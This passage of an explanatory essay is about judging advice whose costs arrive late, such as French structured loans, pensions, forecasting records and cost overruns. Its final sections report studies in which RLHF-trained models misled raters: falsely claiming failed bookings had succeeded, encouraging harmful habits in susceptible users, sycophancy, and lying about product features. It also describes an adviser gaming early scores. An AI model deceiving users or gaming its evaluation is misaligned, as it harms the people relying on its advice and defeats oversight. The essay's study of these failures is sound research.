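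The costs appeared after the financial crisis, as the franc rose and the guaranteed periods ended. In a sample of 49 loans tied to exchange rates, some interest rates went above 50%. Lyon paid €425 million to get out of loans with a face value of €217 million. From 2014 the central government covered about half of such exit costs for more than 600 local governments, financed partly by a new tax on banks. Taxpayers across France therefore helped pay for decisions made in other towns. Fajeau and colleagues found that the exposed municipalities cut investment sharply.

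Voters reacted too, but not very precisely. Most of them probably learned about the loans when *Libération* published its list in September 2011, and the next council elections were in 2014. Daniele and colleagues compared municipalities with and without Dexia loans, using their own instrument, the distance to towns that had bought shares in Dexia's predecessor in 1994. Municipalities with the loans were 23 percentage points more likely to have a far-left or far-right list on the ballot, and the sitting mayor's party lost votes whether or not the mayor stood again. The rise in extreme candidacies did not depend on how expensive the loan had become or on whether a mayor seeking re-election was responsible for it.

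Daniele and colleagues suggest that voters took the loan scandal as a sign that mainstream politicians in general were incompetent. The politicians who had signed the loans faced the 2008 election before the costs were visible, and their successors shared the blame in 2014.

### Did the politicians know?

The politicians may not have understood what they were signing. Antoine Alfieri, the former deputy mayor in charge of Saint-Étienne's finances, told the inquiry that he was not a finance specialist and perhaps had not known how to read the information he was given.

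Pérignon and Vallée doubt that ignorance explains the whole market for structured loans. Among towns of the same size, mayors from highly educated professions were more likely to use these loans than other mayors, and senior civil servants were the most likely of all. Large cities also used them more than small ones, even though large cities can afford financial staff and consultants.

They also considered more innocent explanations. A council might have wanted protection against bad years, but local revenues had little or no correlation with the indices that set the interest rates. It might have been unable to get an ordinary loan, but 106 of the 293 large governments already had one and bought the risky part separately. Or it might have been making a sensible investment for its taxpayers, but then it is odd that it did not tell them.

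None of this shows that a particular mayor understood the risk. A mayor who was a doctor or senior official may not have known how to price an option on the Swiss franc, and may have been more confident than a farmer about signing one. Banks may also have tried harder to sell to big cities. Daniele and colleagues report that Dexia tied staff bonuses to sales of these products and that its sales staff seem to have chosen municipalities partly by size.

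The inquiry was more inclined to believe the politicians, and concluded that local leaders had not always known what they were signing. But much of its evidence came from the borrowers, some of whom were suing their banks and had an incentive to say they had been misled. Jean-Pierre Gorges, who wrote the report, was the mayor of Chartres, a city that had used structured loans and was pleased with the results.

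The election timing is better evidence of motive than the mayors' education is, because mayors do not understand loans any less as an election approaches. But the timing shows only that they wanted the early savings more when one was near. A mayor could want lower interest payments before the vote and still have no real idea what the loan would cost afterwards, and voters would be served just as badly as if the mayor had known.

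### What the banks and advisers gained

Competition had left banks earning almost nothing on ordinary loans to French local governments. In 2007 the average margin was below 0.1 percentage points, which adds up to less than 1.5% of the debt over 15 years. The mark-up built into a structured loan was around 5% of the amount borrowed, although Pérignon and Vallée describe that figure as anecdotal. Consultants at Finance Active estimated margins at least twice as high as those the bankers gave the inquiry.

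Customers could not easily see this profit or compare it between banks, because every bank's formula was slightly different. The banks could also earn it more than once, because a council nearing the end of its guaranteed period could swap its loan for a new one, with a few more years of low interest but more risk later. According to Bartolone and Gorges, some banks proposed this every two years and increased their margin each time. The council could not ask other banks for offers, because it was tied to the original contract. Each new deal also postponed the higher rate, which suited the politician.

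Many councils hired consultants to help them choose loans, but this did not always help. Michel Klopfer, an adviser who had opposed structured loans from the start, told the inquiry that the city of Rouen and the Saint-Étienne metropolitan authority had offered to pay consultants solely in proportion to first-year savings. In the example above, the first year's saving is 2 on a debt of 100, so a consultant on a 10% fee would earn 0.2 for recommending the structured loan and nothing for recommending the ordinary one, and could collect the fee 14 years before the loan ended. Finance Active said it charged a fixed annual subscription instead, which gave it no such reason to prefer one loan over another.

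### Pensions that fewer taxpayers notice

Costs can also arrive late without a bank designing a product to delay them. American states and cities pay their employees partly in pensions, and a pension promised today may have no visible cost to taxpayers for decades. *Shrouded Costs of Government* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2014) presents a model to explain why so much public-sector pay takes this form.

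In the model, two candidates compete by promising wages and pensions to public workers. Only some voters hear each promise, and fewer hear about pensions than about wages. Taxpayers rely on the news, but public workers can also hear about the promises from their union.

Suppose every voter has a 50% chance of hearing about a wage promise from the news and a 10% chance of hearing about a pension promise, and workers independently have an 80% and a 16% chance of hearing about them from their union. Then 90% of workers hear about the wage promise, 1.8 times the 50% of taxpayers who do. About 24% of workers hear about the pension promise, 2.4 times the 10% of taxpayers who do. A candidate who promises bigger pensions therefore wins more workers' votes for each taxpayer's vote lost than one who spends the same money on wages.

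Both candidates promise too much in pensions and too little in wages. Workers would be better off with higher wages and lower pensions at the same total cost, because in the model they cannot borrow against their pensions while they are young. Glaeser and Ponzetto cite research on Illinois teachers, who declined to trade some cash for future pension benefits worth substantially more.

In this model, even taxpayers who hear nothing correctly guess what politicians will do. But a candidate who promised smaller pensions would gain no votes from taxpayers who never heard the promise. So knowing that politicians generally put off costs may not be enough, and voters may need to know which politician is doing it and by how much.

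If this is right, pensions should be lower where they get more public attention. State control brings more media attention than city control, but it also means that more of the workers vote in the elections that decide their pay, which tends to raise pensions. Glaeser and Ponzetto compared two states with central control, Massachusetts and Ohio, with two that leave more to local governments, California and Pennsylvania. Pensions seemed somewhat less generous under central control, mainly because employees had to contribute more. They acknowledge that four states are too few to support a firm conclusion.

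### Putting future costs into today's accounts

The most direct remedy is *accrual accounting*, which records a cost when a government takes on the obligation, even if it will pay later. Bartolone and Gorges discuss one way of applying it to structured loans, in which the council would have to set aside the difference whenever a contract charges less than the market rate. In the example, the council would pay 2 a year and set aside another 2, so its accounts would show a cost of 12 over the first three years, the same as for the ordinary loan. The politician would no longer have a better budget to show voters. If the dollar fell to 0.80 francs, the structured loan would cost 276 more than the ordinary one over the next twelve years. The reserve of 6 would cover little of that, so the rule works mainly by making the loan less tempting.

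The inquiry offers some support for this approach. French companies already had to make provision for such risks, and the inquiry credits that rule with almost eliminating these loans in the private sector. But Pérignon and Vallée note that banks typically required collateral for such contracts from companies but not from councils, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to accounting.

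A weak rule may achieve little. French counties had been required since 2005 to set money aside once a risk appeared, yet at the end of 2007 they held 46% of the structured debt in Pérignon and Vallée's sample of large governments. Some of that debt may have predated the rule, but a rule that applies only once a risk "appears" is easy to comply with while the interest rate is still 2%.

Valuing the contract at market prices from the start would be stricter. If the mark-up was about 5%, the accounts would have shown a loss of about 5 on the first day. Pérignon and Vallée prefer this, combined with compulsory disclosure, to banning the loans. The inquiry wanted tighter limits on the products themselves, including a ban on formulas that multiply changes in an index. It also proposed suspending mayors' delegated power to sign loans once the official campaign begins, two weeks before the vote.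 That would stop last-minute deals but miss most of the extra borrowing that Pérignon and Vallée found over the 12 to 18 months before the election.

A similar remedy for pensions is pre-funding, in which the government and its employees pay into a fund while the employees are still working. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, this reduces pensions because workers feel the cost themselves. In practice, many American plans have counted as fully funded only because they assumed very high returns. If the people promising the pensions can also choose the assumptions, they can still hide much of the cost.

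### Holding back the reward

Another option is to leave the accounts alone and change when advisers are paid. Under *deferred pay*, the adviser waits for part of the fee until more results are in. Under *clawback*, the adviser receives the fee at once but must return it if the advice turns out badly. Holmström's work on late information gives a reason to expect these arrangements to help. The French loans do not test this, because the evidence about consultants' fees comes from testimony, not from a comparison of contracts. We can still work out how each arrangement would have affected the consultant on a 10% fee.

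Clawback alone would not have been enough. The consultant would earn 0.2 for recommending the structured loan and might later have to give it back, but would earn nothing for recommending the ordinary loan. Even with a 90% chance of losing the fee, the consultant would do better recommending the structured loan.

A better arrangement would be to offer the same fee for either recommendation and withhold it if the chosen loan ended up costing more than the alternative. The ordinary loan would then be the safe choice. But at 5% interest, a fee paid 15 years late is worth less than half as much today, and the consultant's firm may not last that long. A shorter delay would be easier to arrange, but would have to extend well past the guaranteed period.

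The consultant had advised the city to bet on the exchange rate, so it is reasonable to judge the consultant on the size of that bet, even if nobody could have predicted the franc. Unpredictability would be a fair defence if the exchange rate had simply happened to affect the city's finances.

None of this does much about elected politicians. Their main reward is holding office, and a city can't take back a mayor's six years in the job the way it can ask a consultant to return a fee.

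### When an AI adviser is scored too early

An AI adviser could produce the same pattern with no intent to deceive and no information about a coming election. Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose its loans and scores it on the interest paid over the first three years. Over that period, the structured loan costs 6 and the ordinary loan costs 12. If the developer trains the system on these scores, or tries several versions and keeps the one that scores best, the resulting system will probably recommend structured loans, and it may have no estimate of what happens in the fourth year.

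This can happen whenever some options have low early costs and high later ones, the advice is scored before the later costs arrive, and the score influences which advice is kept. We would need experiments to measure how strongly training on early results pushes real models in this direction. An AI system that can search thousands of possible contracts is also more likely than a busy finance department to find the one that looks best at the time of scoring.

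Pérignon and Vallée's comparison of bodies with and without an election suggests a way to investigate such a system. The city could give it the same decision many times, changing only the stated date for evaluating the advice. If the system recommends contracts whose costs begin just after whatever date it is given, it is responding to the deadline. If it always recommends contracts with low early costs, it has probably learned a fixed habit from its training or selection. The city would want to correct both. It could correct the habit by changing the score used in training, but a system that responds to deadlines might behave well whenever its inputs indicated a long evaluation.

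Scoring the system on all 15 years would remove the advantage of delay, but the city would have to wait 15 years for the score. A quicker method, borrowed from accrual accounting, is to include an estimate of the later costs in the score when the advice is given. For a loan tied to the franc, the city can get that estimate from market prices. The chance that a floodwall will fail in 20 years has no market price, so someone has to estimate it. If the city leaves that to the same AI adviser, the adviser can improve its score with an optimistic estimate, much as pension plans can look better funded by assuming high returns.

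## What happens when expert forecasts are checked against events

Anyone who scores advice before its results are known has to rely on estimates of those results, so the accuracy of past estimates matters. Researchers have compared several kinds of estimate with what happened, including experts' political forecasts, promoters' cost estimates for transport projects, and governments' forecasts of their own budgets.

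### Two decades of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to growth in emerging markets.

Collins describes the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each was. Once the result was known, Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on *discrimination*, meaning whether they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not. An expert who always split the points evenly might be well calibrated but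 would show no discrimination.

The average expert's forecasts were only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted existing trends would continue, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. More sophisticated statistical models easily beat the experts. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, did better on both measures than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

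The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock's test was too hard on the experts because Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers. Easier questions would have put the experts further ahead of random guessing. They would also have helped the rule of predicting more of the same, so the experts might still have done worse than it.

Tetlock could score the experts because each forecast had a date and a fixed set of outcomes, and because he tallied the results himself. A columnist who writes that a government "may face serious difficulties" can hardly ever be wrong, because the forecast has no date and no defined outcomes.

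### The experts' defences

Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed. Many had changed their minds less than they had said they would if they were wrong, and they gave reasons why the failure should not count. Some of these reasons are good, but in each one the expert disputes one of the five conditions for judging advice by results.

Some experts whose forecasts failed said they had been *nearly right*. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about one percentage point, so anyone who had forecast a vote to leave could say that a slightly better campaign would have proved them right. This defence asks for credit for an event that nobody observed, but judging by results requires an observed result. The close vote suggests that the expert understood Quebec fairly well, but it does not excuse overconfidence. Under the squared-error rule, an expert who gave a vote to leave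 a 95% chance gets a penalty of 0.90, while one who gave it 55% gets 0.30, and the closeness of the vote supports the second forecast. The defence should also apply to forecasts that only narrowly came true, but Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts came true seldom said they had nearly been wrong.

An expert who claims to have been "right but early" is asking to be judged over a longer period, which can be reasonable. An engineer who warned in 1985 that a New Orleans canal wall would fail within ten years would have been wrong in 1995, but city officials who dismissed the warning then would have regretted it when canal walls failed in 2005. The principal can count the first forecast as a mistake about timing and ask for a new date. Without a new date, the forecast can never be proved wrong. A yearly probability would have been better still. If the chance of failure is 5% a year, the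 wall has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, so ten years without a failure is only weak evidence against the warning.

In the third defence, the expert blames an *unforeseeable shock*, such as an assassination or a financial crisis. The expert is disputing attribution, much as Holmström's repairman might blame a part he could not control. This defence is fair if the forecast depended on stated conditions and something outside them went wrong. It is much weaker if shocks of some kind are common, because the expert should then have been less certain. Over hundreds of forecasts, shocks should make some bad forecasts turn out right as well as some good ones turn out wrong.

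If experts decide when these defences apply, they judge their own work and may never face consequences. The principal can prevent much of this by agreeing in advance what would count as a failure and who will decide.

Tetlock kept the experts' names confidential, so nobody could lose a job over a bad score. His later work made scoring more public and much faster. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, and that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. Quick scoring made it possible to measure that improvement. Most of the questions looked between a month and a year ahead, whereas in Tetlock's first study accuracy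 had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

### The cost of railways, bridges and roads

Cost forecasts for public works are easier to score than political ones, because the budget and the final accounts are both in money. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, collected 258 transport projects from 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They measured

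overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

after removing inflation, and took the estimate that decision-makers had when they decided to build.

Actual costs were higher than the estimate in 86% of projects, and 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasters had not improved over the 70 years the projects covered. For the 111 projects with a known decision date, the date made no detectable difference to the size of the overrun.

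Critics have questioned the choice of estimate. Engineers know much more about a project when they sign the construction contract than when a government first approves it, so the contract price would be a fairer standard for judging builders. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues agree, but reply that they wanted to judge the information governments had used to make their decisions. They acknowledge that their sample was not representative, but think it probably understates overruns because managers of the worst projects have the most reason to withhold their accounts. Later samples, the largest with 2,062 projects, gave similar results.

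The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan to completion. The expected cost of a project rose by an average of 28% between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead for construction and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise. Chapman also studied Swedish roads and railways, but used late estimates, made after most of the increase had already happened. Chapman puts the typical overrun at 2.7% and doubts that deception and excessive optimism are as widespread as Flyvbjerg believes.

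Sweden is supposed to reconsider each transport project at several stages, but when it revises its plan every four years, it usually drops only a few, and often none. The early cost estimate therefore matters most, although it is also the least reliable. Someone who wants a railway built only has to keep that estimate low until the project enters the plan.

### Deception, optimism or selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the best explanation for the overruns was lying. They argued that honest mistakes would have made estimates too high about as often as too low, and that experienced forecasters would have learned from decades of overruns. Promoters gain when a project goes ahead and seldom suffer when it costs too much. American transit planners and engineers told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had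 repeatedly lowered cost estimates and raised passenger forecasts for a local politician. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not regard their statistics as final proof, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

Optimism is harder to rule out than the 2002 paper suggests. The company that built the Channel Tunnel told investors in 1987 that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Its directors may have deliberately misled investors or may have believed that everything would go to plan. By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues were calling the root cause of cost overruns "behavioral bias", which covers both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation.

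Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a flaw in the statistical argument. Suppose that a city can build either of two tunnels, each of which would cost 100. Honest engineers estimate each at 80 or 120, with equal probability, and the city builds the one that looks cheaper. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is 80. The chosen tunnel therefore goes over budget three-quarters of the time, and its estimate averages 90, although nobody lied and the estimates were right on average. If the estimate for the rejected tunnel was too high, the city never finds out, because it doesn't build that tunnel.

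To see how large this effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 candidates for a Swedish transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated. At 50%, they cost about 30% more, which is close to the average overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. The selected projects were still much better value than a random choice would have been.

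Selection can also explain why rail projects overran more than road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that promoters of large rail projects have more reason to lie, because they often need to win a vote or a grant, whereas many American road agencies receive money by formula. But tougher competition also increases selection bias, so honest estimates could produce the same pattern.

The lack of improvement over 70 years is a problem for both explanations that assume honest error. Selection bias should have shrunk if estimates became more precise, and optimists should have learned to expect overruns. Selection bias could have stayed the same, though, if competition grew or projects became more difficult. We cannot tell from the overruns alone how much deception there was. Wachs's interviews are better evidence that some planners deceived people, and Eliasson and Fosgerau agree that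 deception occurs.

A principal who has seen a string of overruns therefore has good reason to distrust the next estimate, but not to accuse the estimator of lying. The same applies to any adviser whose recommendations the principal follows only when they look attractive.

### Putting old results into new estimates

Since 2003 Britain has required large transport projects to use *reference class forecasting*. Planners find similar finished projects, see how far their costs differed from the estimates, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. If similar projects usually cost 40% more than expected, an estimate of £100 million becomes £140 million.

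Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% in 50 projects before the rule to 5% in 39 projects after it. The earlier projects were large public projects of all kinds, but the later ones were all in transport, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Park therefore also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used the method.

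| | Britain, with the method | United States, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of finishing within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that did so | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Range | 58% under budget to 176% over | 33% under budget to 127% over |

With only 39 projects, Britain's 62% could easily have arisen by chance from a true rate of 50%, but the American shortfall is too large to dismiss as chance. The comparison suggests that the British method set more realistic budgets, although Park's figures leave out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning.

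More realistic budgets do not necessarily mean better predictions for individual projects. Adding 38% to every estimate would have removed an average overrun of about that size without anyone learning more about any particular bridge. British projects still varied about as widely around their average as those in the 2002 sample. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that adding the same percentage to every estimate also leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so the government may still choose the wrong ones. Promoters may also lower their estimates because they expect the adjustment, or builders may spend a larger budget because it is available.

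Flyvbjerg himself expected the method to achieve little where promoters misled people on purpose. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired it, thought it could help even then if independent agencies checked the estimates. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns in Norway fell sharply after outside reviewers began examining early cost estimates.

Past forecasting errors have changed later advice in Britain because the rule requires planners to use them. The record of errors also needs updating, and the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes work to revise the adjustments using data from newer British and international projects.

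### Governments forecasting their own budgets

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official budget forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, according to a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER (*Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts*, 2011). Selection among competing projects cannot explain these errors, because governments publish budget forecasts every year whether or not the forecasts look good.

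The bias was larger in booms, perhaps because forecasters honestly expected good times to continue. A worldwide financial crisis during the period would also have made many governments look too optimistic at once.

Euro countries provide better evidence of a motive. European rules limited their deficits to 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most countries that had exceeded the limit forecast every year that they would soon be back under it, until the crisis of 2010 and sometimes even then. The rule made the bias worse. Frankel and Schreger, in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, argue that biased forecasts can defeat such a rule. A government that expects a deficit of 4% can avoid unpopular cuts by forecasting 2.5%. Errors of that size were average in forecasts made three years ahead.

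Frankel contrasts these countries with Chile, where the government had independent experts set some of the most important assumptions in its forecasts. One panel estimates the long-run price of copper, which has a large effect on government revenue, and another estimates the trend in economic growth. Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms, and the government ran surpluses in the good years before the financial crisis.

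Many other countries have created *independent fiscal institutions*, public bodies that assess or produce budget forecasts without taking orders from the finance ministry. The OECD's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) lists several studies that link them to smaller forecast errors and less bias. In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because countries created these bodies in different years, the researchers could compare changes in forecast errors between countries that had one and countries that did not. Errors fell in forecasts of economic growth, government revenue and government spending. However, governments may create such a body when they are already trying to improve their forecasts.

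These bodies can help by publishing a ministry's past errors, which can embarrass it, or by challenging a forecast before parliament votes on the budget. Chile went further by taking part of the forecast away from the government.

### Scoring AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions with set resolution dates, so a principal can build a track record for them much faster than for a human expert. Testers have to ask about events that have not happened yet, or that at least happened after the system's training data ends, because the system may otherwise have read the answer.

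ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, checks forecasts against events, using questions from prediction markets and from public data on subjects such as the economy and armed conflict. In October 2025 the institute reported an error score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The score is based on squared error, so lower is better. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

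The benchmark's questions cover periods from a week to ten years. But it began in July 2024, so the scores published in October 2025 could not include any forecast made more than about 15 months in advance. Forecasts that models made in 2024 about 2034 cannot be scored until then. A good record over one year is useful to a finance ministry preparing next year's budget, but it is much weaker evidence for planning a floodwall, especially since human experts who did reasonably well over short periods were close to guessing when they forecast five years ahead.

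A city could get some evidence earlier by asking an AI adviser to break its long-term forecast into smaller ones with dates. For the floodwall, these might cover the cost of each stage of construction, how far the ground will sink in the first two years, and how much water will seep through in an ordinary storm. Someone other than the adviser should choose the questions and take the measurements. If the ground is sinking faster than the adviser predicted, the city can act without waiting for a hurricane.

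## Experiments that reward AI advice before or after its results are known

AI developers also have to decide when to judge advice, and because they judge it during training, their choice affects the kind of adviser they get. Most chat models learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so they rate advice before anyone has acted on it.

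### What models learn from ratings given on the spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In another, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it. After RLHF, the models were hardly more correct, but people approved of their answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and of their programs 14 points more often. People also mistook wrong answers for right ones about 24 points more often, and faulty programs for working ones about 18 points more often. The models had learned to present invented evidence more convincingly and to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests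 people tended to try.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports serious faults in this study's code. The code cut the stories so short that the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer more than 85% of the questions. It also left the story out of the reward model's input. Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the faults left in, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

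The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but it may be a better guide to what happens when results come late. An official who rates a 20-year plan on the day it arrives, much like a reward model without the story, can't check the answer and has to go by how convincing it sounds.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users could see only what the model wrote, and they tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller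 would discover the truth only after giving the rating.

In another setting, users described a harmful habit to the model as they might to a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging the habit, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage only them. An auditor who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. When they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking.

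Something similar seems to have happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users found it too ready to flatter and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem along with other changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

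### Showing raters the result first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested *hindsight feedback*, in which the rater sees the results of the advice, real or simulated, before rating it. Their chatbots advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the price.

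The advisers were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the results and supplied the ratings. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 examples in which a customer preferred one conversation to another, and used 10,000 of them for training and the rest for validation. They measured how well the customer did as follows:

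- Buying nothing has a utility of 0.
- Buying something that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1.
- Buying something suitable has a utility equal to the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer was choosing among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was not listed. Buying the $1,438 set scored 1, buying the $1,860 set scored 0.77, and buying the $1,010 set scored −1 if it lacked 8K. The adviser trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

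The table gives the average results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task.

| When simulated customers gave the ratings used in training | Satisfaction with the trained adviser (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing results simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After seeing results simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

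Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was below 0, the score for buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative score, so at least 71% of customers must have made one. Hindsight feedback made the adviser useful on average, but the average utility of 0.18 was still low, given that the best available purchase scores 1.

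These results come from a training method in which the adviser keeps producing new answers and adjusting to the reward model's scores. When the adviser instead learned from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate ratings lowered utility only to −0.51. This suggests that an adviser does more harm when it has more opportunity to adapt to a flawed rating.

The advisers on restaurants and courses showed the same pattern. Training on shopping conversations also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before this training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training on hindsight feedback.

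Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try the shopping task. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half consulted one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the adviser after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and all participants rated the adviser again. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

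| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two advisers almost equally until they saw the results. A government choosing between them on first impressions would have had no reason to prefer the better one. However, the purchases were pretend, the chatbots' replies had been written in advance, and both the simulated and the human customers learned the result within minutes.

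Hindsight feedback did not stop every kind of misleading advice. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the adviser trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A customer who then learns that the racks do adjust will be satisfied without ever finding out about the cheaper model. In this version of the method, the rating depended on what the customer learned about the chosen item, so leaving out the alternatives did not lower it. When Liang and colleagues showed the rater full information about every option, ratings and utility matched more closely. That information is available for products in a shop, but not for a flood defence that a city never built.

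### When the adviser simulates its own results

The last row of the first table is the most surprising. The adviser's own model simulated the results, and hindsight feedback still helped. Liang and colleagues argue that this works because the simulation is independent of what the adviser told the customer. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating depend on

immediate value = Σ b(s | conversation) × U(choice, s)

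hindsight value = Σ P(s | facts) × U(choice, s)

where s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K or not, and U is the utility of the customer's choice in that state. In the immediate rating, b is the probability that the customer gives to s after talking to the adviser. In the hindsight rating, P is the simulator's probability, and the developer can keep the conversation from affecting it by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The adviser can still influence the choice, but it can no longer make the choice look better by raising the customer's hopes.

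Suppose that only one television is in the customer's price range, and that it has a 10% chance of having 8K. If the adviser honestly says so, the customer buys nothing and the utility is 0. If the adviser instead promises that the set has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The immediate value of the purchase is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. A simulator that is not given the conversation values the purchase at 0.10 − 0.90, or −0.80, so hindsight feedback penalises the lie. But if the simulator is given the promise and its probability of 8K rises to 70%, the value becomes 0.40 and hindsight feedback rewards the lie, as it would at any probability above 50%. This is a form of leakage, because the adviser's words influence the rating of its advice.

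Keeping the conversation out of the prompt does not correct mistakes that the adviser and the simulator share. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain kind of floodwall never fails, it will recommend that wall and then simulate its success. Training then rewards the error, even though the adviser has no incentive to lie. The good result from using the adviser's own model as the simulator is weak evidence on this point, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a particular feature. Predicting how a pension reform will turn out is much harder, so a model is more likely to make the same mistake as both adviser and simulator.

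A simulation that covers many years also cannot easily leave out the advice. A city that believes its new wall is safe may spend less on maintenance and allow more houses behind it. A realistic simulation has to include the effects of believing the adviser's report without assuming that the report is true. A developer could check for that mistake with Della Penna's test for leakage, by seeing whether a change in the adviser's wording makes the simulated wall stronger.

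### Rewarding only plans that people can follow

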